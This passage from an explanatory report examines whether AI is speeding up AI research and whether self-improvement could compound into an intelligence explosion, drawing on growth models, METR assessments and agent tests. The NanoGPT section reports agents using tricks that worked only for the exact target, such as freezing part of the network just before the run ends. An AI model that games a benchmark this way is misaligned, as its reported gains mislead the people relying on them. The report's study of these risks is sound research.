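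The third weakness is that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of real research. Estimates from actual use vary widely. Anthropic's *Economic Research* compared METR's two-hour horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the company's own records. In those records, the model reached 50% success at about 3.5 hours when customers' software called it directly, and at about 19 hours in the Claude.ai chat application. People in a chat choose what to ask for and can correct the model, so the 19-hour figure is closer to a measure of a person and a model together. OpenAI's agents had to finish without help, and their success rates in October imply a horizon of a little over two hours on the company's own research. A long horizon on METR's suite is good evidence that a model can carry out a well-specified piece of work, but it doesn't mean the model can be left alone with a research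 project for the same length of time.

### Judging research decisions

Research also requires choosing experiments and interpreting their results, and AI is weakest at this. Anthropic has doubts about Claude's judgement, and OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report also criticized their agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

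Epoch AI tested judgement more systematically in November 2026, when it gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a system that is supposed to check itself. Epoch's work is mostly analysis and writing about AI, so the result may not apply to training models, where researchers can often tell from a measured score whether an idea works.

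An agent with poor judgement about which experiments to run wastes computing power, even if it does everything else quickly. If one in five of a researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, but only one in twenty of an agent's does, the agent has to run four times as many experiments to find the same number of improvements. It can do that only if the laboratory has the computing power to spare.

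### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Each of these measures covers only part of the research process. The most important evidence on whether the whole process has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

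The central estimate, from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

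Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors had a considerable influence in late 2025. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), or 1.3 times using the estimate that includes all developers.

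The 80% is the least certain number in the assessment and the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. There was also no control group. The finding still deserves considerable weight. METR saw data on unreleased models, which show the acceleration much more clearly than public models do, and its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A separate METR report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

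### How the figures fit together

Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code but leads only a quarter of its research, and no model could do Epoch's work to Epoch's standard. These seemingly contradictory results are easier to compare when converted into a common unit, the factor by which AI speeds up work.

| Finding | Implied speed-up | What the conversion assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of the work | 1.35 | These tasks take people no time at all, and AI gives no help with the others |
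| OpenAI staff would trade 40% of their team for agents | 1.7 | A team's output is proportional to its size |
| Heavy users at Anthropic report a doubling | 2 | People judge their own output correctly |
| Anthropic produces eight times as much code | 2.8 | Coding was half the job, and the new code is as good as the old |
| Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast | 1.7 | AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration |

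The first four rows measure how much work people get done, and the last measures how fast the models improve. Even if all the figures were exact, the last could well be lower than the others, because doubling researchers' work doesn't double progress if computing power doesn't keep up. The 1.35 figure is probably too low, since Claude also helps with many tasks it doesn't lead, and the 2.8 figure is probably too high because of the quality of the code.

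Claude's high share of the code is also compatible with its low share of the research. An engineer may specify a change in detail and have Claude write every line, in which case Claude gets credit for all the code but doesn't lead the task. Similarly, an agent can do nine steps of an analysis well but miss the most important finding in the tenth. It would then fail by a demanding employer's standard, even though it saved the employer days of work.

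The weaker form of the assumption therefore holds. AI systems already do enough research to speed up progress at one leading company, most likely making it between a third faster and twice as fast. Whether this acceleration can sustain itself depends on how much each gain adds to the next. The stronger claim, that AI could do all of the research as well as people and at the same cost, was still false in November 2026. AI systems fell short mainly in judgement, which is also what the available measures capture least well.

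Companies could make this much easier to judge. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced, how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company, and how they divide research spending among people, data and different uses of compute. Companies could also report how many hours people spent on each step of a typical project before they had agents, and how many they spend now. That would give a direct estimate of the share of work that AI leaves to people, which none of the published figures provides.

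## Checking whether each gain leads to a larger one

If AI doubled the speed of research permanently but only once, progress would speed up and then slow down again as the easier ideas ran out. For progress to keep accelerating by itself, each gain in AI has to speed up research by more than it makes the next gain harder to find. Economists have studied whether research effort can keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas since the 1990s, and most models of recursive self-improvement start from their work.

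### The Jones model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a simple rule for technological progress:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as many improvements. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same number of researchers can achieve.

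With a fixed staff, growth therefore always slows down. To keep the growth rate constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort supports λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the return to research. (Several papers write it as r, which is confusing because others use r for the exponent in the equation that follows.)

AI changes the picture because it can supply the researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord explains how recent models do this. Suppose that AI can do all of the research as well as people can. The number of AI researchers that a company can run is then its computing power, C, times the efficiency of its AI, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's rule gives

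dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, everything in front of A is a constant, k. With r for the exponent, the rule becomes

dA/dt = kA^r

The exponent r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is when the return to research is above 1. r equals the sum a + (b × c) in the condition of Cunningham and colleagues, because both are the percentage by which discovery speeds up when efficiency rises by 1%.

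If efficiency starts at 1, the solution for r = 1 is exponential growth, A = e^(kt). For any other r it is

A = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

When r is between 0 and 1, the bracket grows steadily and A rises as a power of time. With r at 0.5, A eventually grows as the square of time. When r is above 1, the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at time 1/((r − 1)k), where A becomes infinite. In all these cases, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long the doublings take if k is 0.69 a year, which would double efficiency every year if growth were exponential.

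| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 years | 1.69 years | 2.39 years | Growth slows but never stops |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | Growth stays exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.85 years | 0.60 years | 0.42 years | The curve becomes vertical after 2.9 years |

Human population growth is a precedent for growth with r above 1. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an r of about 2. That growth eventually slowed. Ord thinks a vertical curve is harder to reach than the equation suggests, because each round of improvement takes time.

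In the model, A stands for efficiency, so the number of AI researchers grows but none of them gets smarter. This assumption is conservative, because real AI systems would probably improve in both ways.

A loop whose return to research, r, is below 1 can still be fast for a while. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI has just taken over all AI research and the capacity of AI software now doubles in one month. If r is 0.7, each further doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet the software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

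### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence is in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of computer chips on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds examples from medicine and farming. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

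Thorstad uses this evidence against the singularity hypothesis. He argues that AI systems doing research would also face declining productivity, because the difficulty lies in the research problems and doesn't depend on who works on them. Even a small decline, repeated over many rounds of self-improvement, would become very large.

Both points are right, but research effort also compounds, and rising difficulty prevents acceleration only if it outpaces the growth of the workforce. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then after ten doublings of efficiency, the same percentage gain takes 32 times as much work as at the start, but the same chips can run 1,024 times as many AI researchers.

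Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which is a return to research of about 5. Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet progress in the field might well have accelerated if chips could have done the research.

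The return looks much lower for the economy as a whole, where Bloom and colleagues' central estimate for American productivity implies a value of about 0.3. At that value, with λ at 1, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last, and a feedback loop would fade almost immediately.

This low figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, refitted the model to the same data and got a similar return, 0.25, but they couldn't show with confidence that the number of researchers had affected productivity at all. The two had risen so closely together that, for estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of data were only about as informative as three independent observations.

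Software is closer to AI, and the estimates of Erdil and colleagues for software are much higher.

| Field | Return to research | Uncertainty | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |

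The chess estimate has by far the best data. It compares 255 measurements of the chess program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024 with the number of tests its developers ran each day. Each of the other four estimates compares a single figure for how fast efficiency grew with a count of people who published in the field. Their ranges are wide, and only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1.

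The last column gives estimates from a simpler method, which divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both have grown steadily for long enough. For Stockfish, whose efficiency jumped in 2020 when it began to evaluate positions with a neural network, the simpler estimate was almost three times too high. The figure of 5 for chips comes from the same method, but it would still be above 1 if divided by three.

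Forethought focuses particularly on computer vision and reports that preliminary work at Epoch AI found a return at least as high for language models. It concludes that software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating once AI had automated AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden guess that, if a software intelligence explosion happened, there would be a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress occurring in less than one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress occurring in that time.

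The central estimates favor a return above 1, but data from the field with the best data suggest a return below 1. The estimate also depends on which input is used. The faster the input grows, the lower the estimated return, and the staff of a few leading companies can grow much faster than the number of people who publish on AI. For AI, the evidence can't yet distinguish a return of 0.8 from one of 1.5.

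### A calibration for today's AI

AI does only part of the research today, so a return above 1 is not enough to make progress accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calibrate a condition that also covers partial automation. They start from a + (b × c) > 1 and split b, the effect of AI capability on discovery, into two steps: better AI adds to research effort, and more research effort leads to more discoveries. Subtracting a from both sides and dividing by 1 − a then gives

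return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They calculate the return to research simply by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Leading companies' staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort also triples every year. The return is then ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

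Cunningham and colleagues base their measure of capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across many models, ten times as much training compute goes with a score about 15 points higher. They define capability as the exponential of the index, so 1% more compute goes with about 6.5% more capability (an elasticity of 6.5). They assume that better algorithms raise the score just as more compute does.

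Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, weather forecasting and protein folding, and he doubts that intelligence can explode with such returns. But points on an index are an arbitrary unit, and linear gains are enough for acceleration if each point multiplies research productivity by a large enough factor.

With a return of 1 and an elasticity of 6.5, progress accelerates only if the effect of capability on research effort exceeds 1 / (1 × 6.5), or 0.154. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%, because one more point takes about 15% more efficiency, and keeping up the pace then takes about 15% more research effort. If the new model supplies exactly that much, progress continues at the same speed without outside help, and if it supplies more, progress accelerates.

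Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points less. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in a staff survey. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is less than the required 15%, so the loop was not sustaining itself.

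A company that has automated all of its research could reach the 15% threshold just by running more copies of its AI researchers. If the computing power needed to run models falls as fast as the computing power needed to train them, a 15% gain in efficiency lets the company run 15% more AI researchers on the same chips. Any improvement in their quality would then take the company over the threshold. This assumes the AI researchers have enough computing power for their experiments.

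### How fast algorithms are improving

The tripling of efficiency is one of the shakiest inputs. Three estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) agree on about three- to fourfold a year, but others are far higher. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at the figure in its title. (MIRI is the present name of the Singularity Institute.)

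Many of these estimates come from choosing a level of capability, finding the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and measuring how fast the requirement fell. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so each trend line may rest on only a few uncertain data points. Ho's extreme example is GPT-5, which came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

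The estimates also mix different kinds of progress. Some of the gain comes from better data, including text that larger models produce for smaller ones to learn from. DistilBERT, an early model of this kind, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Learning from a larger model greatly reduces the compute needed to catch up with an existing model, but doesn't by itself produce a better one, so estimates based on catching up probably overstate progress at the frontier. Some gains also appear only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could explain less than tenfold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain with small-scale experiments.

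### How firm the verdict is

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and everything else stays the same, the return to research becomes ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%. The observed 9% would be above that threshold, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues published only the first row of the following table. The other rows are calculated from their formula using different growth rates.

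| Efficiency grows each year | Research effort grows each year | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | 1.7 | 9% |
| 3-fold | 4-fold | 0.8 | 19% |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 50-fold | 3-fold | 3.6 | 4% |

If research effort grew faster, the threshold would go back up, because the same progress would have taken more work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Much of that compute serves customers, so its growth is only a rough guide to growth in research effort. If research effort also grows fourfold, a tenfold rise in efficiency gives a threshold of 9.3%, just above the observed gain of 8.7% (the unrounded figure on the same logarithmic scale). OpenAI also said in July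 that the share of its research compute that runs coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which also suggests that a threefold rise in effort may be too low an estimate.

Ho doesn't conclude that an explosion is more likely. The higher rate of progress raises the estimated return, but if much of that progress came from larger training runs, researchers contributed less to it and the true return is lower. He leans against runaway acceleration, though he gives about a 15% chance to a software improvement as extreme as 100,000-fold within a year.

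The simple ratio of growth rates may also overstate the return for AI. If it does so by as much as it did for chess, the 15% threshold rises to about 45%, and even the 7% threshold rises to 22%. The error was much smaller in the other four software fields, so a threefold correction is probably too large.

The estimate of the actual gain is more likely too high than too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also comes from the documentation of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it matches Opus 4.8's 16 points only loosely. And it describes people's work, which is only one input to research. If AI had only doubled research productivity over those 16 points, the gain would be 4.3% a point. In METR's October assessment, AI made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which implies a gain of only 3.4% a point over the same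 range. That measure may be too low, because faster progress also uses up ideas faster.

The calibration also assumes that AI's work and people's work are equally good at overcoming rising difficulty, but a test by METR suggests they aren't. Agents were asked to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People's work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed and kept producing gains for longer. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the complaint that agents exhaust the obvious ideas and then get stuck.

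On these numbers, the loop was unlikely to be sustaining itself in the autumn of 2026. It would have been only if efficiency was growing near the upper estimates and AI was helping about as much as its heaviest users believe. The margin could disappear quickly, because the 9% gain per point is an average over 16 points and the condition depends on the gain from the latest point. If productivity doubled over the first ten points and doubled again over the last six, the gain per point rose from 7% to 12%.

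### Burtsev's reproduction number

Since the speed of progress is much easier to observe than these elasticities, it is tempting to judge the loop by speed alone. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why this can mislead in both directions. Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, defines a reproduction number for AI:

R = χa / σ

Here, *a* is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of this benefit that remains after testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the gain makes further progress. A small gain leads to a larger one in later rounds if R is above 1, and its effects die away if R is below 1.

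Suppose that one point of capability could make research 20% more productive, but half of that benefit is lost, and that each point makes the next 12% harder to gain. R is then 10/12, or 0.83. If the company improves its testing and loses only 30% of the benefit, R rises to 14/12, or 1.17. This crosses Burtsev's threshold of 1 although the model is no more intelligent, so the threshold doesn't correspond to a particular level of intelligence. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives an R of about 0.56, and tenfold growth in efficiency raises it to about 1.2.

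The formula for R doesn't include the general speed of research. In Burtsev's basic model, a company that hires more people and buys more chips makes faster progress, but it also reaches the harder problems sooner, so R stays the same. Fast progress is therefore not evidence of a self-sustaining loop, and that includes the near-doubling of progress that METR found at Anthropic, where spending on compute was growing fourfold a year.

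Slow progress is not evidence against such a loop either. A company's models might gain ten points a year on a test, with each point making the next 15% harder and each improvement taking six months to improve research. If R is 1.1, the loop amplifies its gains, but an extra gain grows by only about 8% a year, which would be invisible in a chart of test scores. To detect the loop, the company would have to measure over several generations of models how much each gain helps research and how much harder the next one is.

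Measuring a single company may not be enough, because improvements spread through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and each gets another 0.4 from the other's gains, the combined R is 1.1, so together they sustain an acceleration that neither could alone.

R may also start above 1 and later fall below it, because some improvements can only go so far. For example, if a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip. In Burtsev's simplest model of a research field with a limit, R halves each time the remaining distance to the limit halves, so an R that starts at 1.5 falls to 0.75 halfway there. A new architecture or a scientific breakthrough could move the limit further away, but the AI systems or their developers would have to find it first.

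## Checking whether all the necessary parts improve together

The calculations so far use a single number for research effort, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In Tadepalli's example, the usual assumptions imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to believe. The same assumptions imply that a company can make up for any weakness in its AI systems by running more copies of them.

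Research consists of many tasks that depend on each other. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. (The growth model in the previous section comes from a different economist, Charles Jones.) Tadepalli includes similar factors in a model of the feedback loop and compares the model with data.

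### Capability and efficiency

In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of inference compute produces on those tasks. If a new AI system writes better code with the same compute, that counts as a gain in efficiency, because the model treats higher quality and lower compute use as interchangeable within a task. Capability rises only when AI can do a task that only people could do before.

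Suppose a company has L human researchers, and its chips can run AI systems that do as much work as X researchers. If AI can do a share s of the tasks, total research output is

R = [s^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks, not Burtsev's measure of difficulty. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the exponent on X is −0.64, so the AI term shrinks toward zero as AI labor grows. That leaves only the human term, which gives the upper limit from the section on AI's research ability. The formula applies as long as each automated task gets at least as much labor as each human one. If there is less AI labor than that, people also work on the automated tasks, and output is L + X.

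The following table, calculated from the formula, shows output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

| AI labor relative to human staff | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 210 | 960 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

Each column shows what happens if AI labor becomes cheaper but the share of tasks that are automated stays the same. With half of the tasks automated, increasing AI labor from 10 times the baseline to 1,000 times raises output only from 4.3 to 5.8. The tasks people still do make up a growing share of the cost of research, and eventually they determine its speed. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

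Each row shows the opposite failure, in which AI learns to do more tasks but needs as much computing power to run as before. With ten times as much AI labor as human labor, automating 90% of the tasks instead of half raises output from 4.3 to 11, but automating 99% adds nothing more. The same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less AI labor. Greater efficiency would let the same chips run more AI researchers. Without it, their number is fixed and progress eventually slows, as it does with a fixed human staff.

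### The two conditions and the estimates

Acceleration can sustain itself in this model only if both of these ratios are above 1:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

All the rates are natural logarithms of yearly factors. The capability return is the number of times the limit in the last row of the table doubles when research effort doubles. It includes σ because that limit rises faster when tasks can replace each other more easily. In the long run, the smaller return determines whether progress speeds up.

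Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing the natural logs of these growth factors (0.92/0.86) gives an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. About 46% of that growth comes from better software, and the rest comes from more training compute, which a self-sustaining loop can't count on. Tadepalli then uses the time people took on 96 of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining human-only work. If half of the work still requires people, one doubling reduces that share to 20% and another to 8%. The resulting capability return is 3.45, with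 a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

To see how often both conditions hold, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges. The efficiency return was above 1 in 56% of them, the capability return in 85%, and both in 49%. In 37% only efficiency fell short, in 7% only capability did, and in the remaining 7% both did. This is the conjunctive problem on a small scale, since each condition is more likely than not to hold, but the two together are about as likely to fail as to hold. The 49% depends on input ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, much of which is weak, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

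### How firm the estimates are

The growth rate of efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty about whether progress accelerates. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove only 24%. Progress accelerated in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

The estimate of 2.5-fold a year is an average of four widely differing figures. The most relevant is based on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the price decline implies 3.2-fold growth a year, but the data cover few models and a short period. Two studies of training compute give 2.7-fold for language models and 2.5-fold for image recognition. The fourth figure, 1.09-fold, counts only improvements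 that work equally well at any scale. Using the price figure alone would raise the efficiency return to 1.36, and using the fourth alone would lower it to 0.10. The result is close to 1 partly because of how Tadepalli weighted these figures, so it is not good evidence that AI is near the threshold.

The capability estimate looks more reliable, but it also depends on limited data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5, so the estimate extrapolates to the projects of weeks or months that matter most in research. Epoch AI points out that real research is also messier than METR's tasks and can mean coordinating five projects at once. No one has directly estimated σ for this kind of work, and the 0.61 figure comes from a general economic model of AI automation.

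The capability condition still holds under either of two pessimistic changes, but not under both together. If each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, the low end of Tadepalli's range, the return falls to about 1.4. If tasks can't replace each other at all, it falls to about 1.3. With both changes, it falls to about 0.5.

As a rough check, Anthropic's own figures show that the share of its research and development that Claude did not lead fell from about 99% in February 2026 to 74% in August. If we treat that share as the human-only share, and software again accounts for 46% of the change, the capability return is only 0.8. This is probably too low, because companies take time to hand over work their AI can already do, and the figures start when Claude led almost nothing. But it suggests that capability could limit the loop more easily than the 85% implies.

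The model also omits important things. It includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments. It treats AI with much better research judgement than any person as just a more efficient worker, although such AI might find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would. Full automation never happens in the model, because some work always remains that only humans can do. If AI took over the last of that work, the capability condition would no longer matter.

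### Gains that stop compounding

Tadepalli's conditions assume that a 1% improvement in AI technology always has the same percentage effect on efficiency and on the human-only share. These effects can vary in practice, so a loop can sustain itself for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to progress in such "growth spurts", because it will be better at improving some parts of model training than others.

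In their example, making a model takes two processes whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose two processes each use 50 units of compute and AI can improve only the second. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5. At the start, a further 1% gain in the second process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. After the tenfold gain it adds about 0.09%, and after the hundredfold gain about 0.01%. The feedback from each 1% gain is then about one-fiftieth of what it was at the start, even though AI is still as good at its part of the work.

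Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a case of AI speeding up its own training. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent in which Gemini models propose programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become starting points for the next attempts. It made an important matrix multiplication routine in Gemini's architecture 23% faster, but this cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up about 5% of the training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only about 5%.

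A 1% saving is valuable at Google's scale, and many small savings can add up, but halving the training time would take 69 such cuts. AlphaEvolve also reduced the engineering work on such routines from weeks to days, freeing experts for other problems. A year later, Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reported that critical parts of Google's infrastructure were using algorithms the agent had optimized. For the gains to compound, however, AlphaEvolve or its successors would have to keep finding new parts of the process to improve.

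Some parts also have a ceiling, like the program that already uses half of a chip's capacity. AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power. But better scheduling can never recover more than the capacity that would otherwise be wasted. A company could find out how much of its progress is a temporary spurt by measuring each component's gains separately and recording which ones came from AI.

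### Low-hanging apples

AI may also be able to make only the easier improvements to a given component. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an algorithm to an apple tree on which each apple is a possible improvement. People can reach every apple, though slowly. Agents pick faster but can reach only a share h of them. After spending H on people and G on agents, the share of apples left on the tree is

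h × e^(−pH − qG) + (1 − h) × e^(−pH)

where p and q are the rates at which people and agents find apples. Suppose that agents can reach 60% of the apples, and that for each thousand dollars p is 0.1 and q is 0.5.

| Spending | Share people find alone | Share agents find alone |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 39% | 55% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 60% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 60% |

Agents achieve more than people on a small budget, but people do better once the budget reaches about $9,000. Doubling the number of agents doesn't fix this, because the additional agents look for the same easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimated that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week to a month, and would then stop making progress.

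In most models of self-improvement, better AI permanently speeds up research. Here, a new AI system instead causes a single jump in progress. It makes discoveries that its predecessor couldn't, and then progress returns to the pace of human researchers. If new systems arrived often, these jumps could look like smooth growth.

The loop can still sustain itself if each harvest helps to build a taller robot. Whether it does depends on how many apples hang just above the current reach. Suppose that picking another 1% of all the apples raises the next robot's reach by 1.5% of the tree's height. If the apples are evenly spread, that extra height holds another 1.5% of the apples, and each harvest is larger than the last. If the apples there are half as dense, the next harvest is only 0.75%, and the process dies out. Nobody knows how dense the apples are above the reach of today's agents. Cunningham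 and Shetty also assume that AI labor is plentiful, so their model covers capability but not Tadepalli's efficiency condition.

### The NanoGPT test

METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun and measured where the two curves cross. It calls this point the expenditure horizon, the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who had spent about 142 hours on six changes that together gave a 9.8% speed-up. It also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every other change, and scaled those estimates up because the model's estimates for the six known changes were too low. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, which at $150 an hour is the $2,500 mentioned in the previous section. This cost hardly changed while people cut the training time from three minutes to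 a minute and a half.

METR then had six AI models try to beat the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each agent had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 found a speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

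Many of the agents' changes also had little use elsewhere. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Others were tricks that worked only for the exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before the end of the run. The best was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by examining where the time went. By comparison, a contributor invented Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights, which cut the training time by 21% in 2024. Developers have since used it for models with a trillion parameters.

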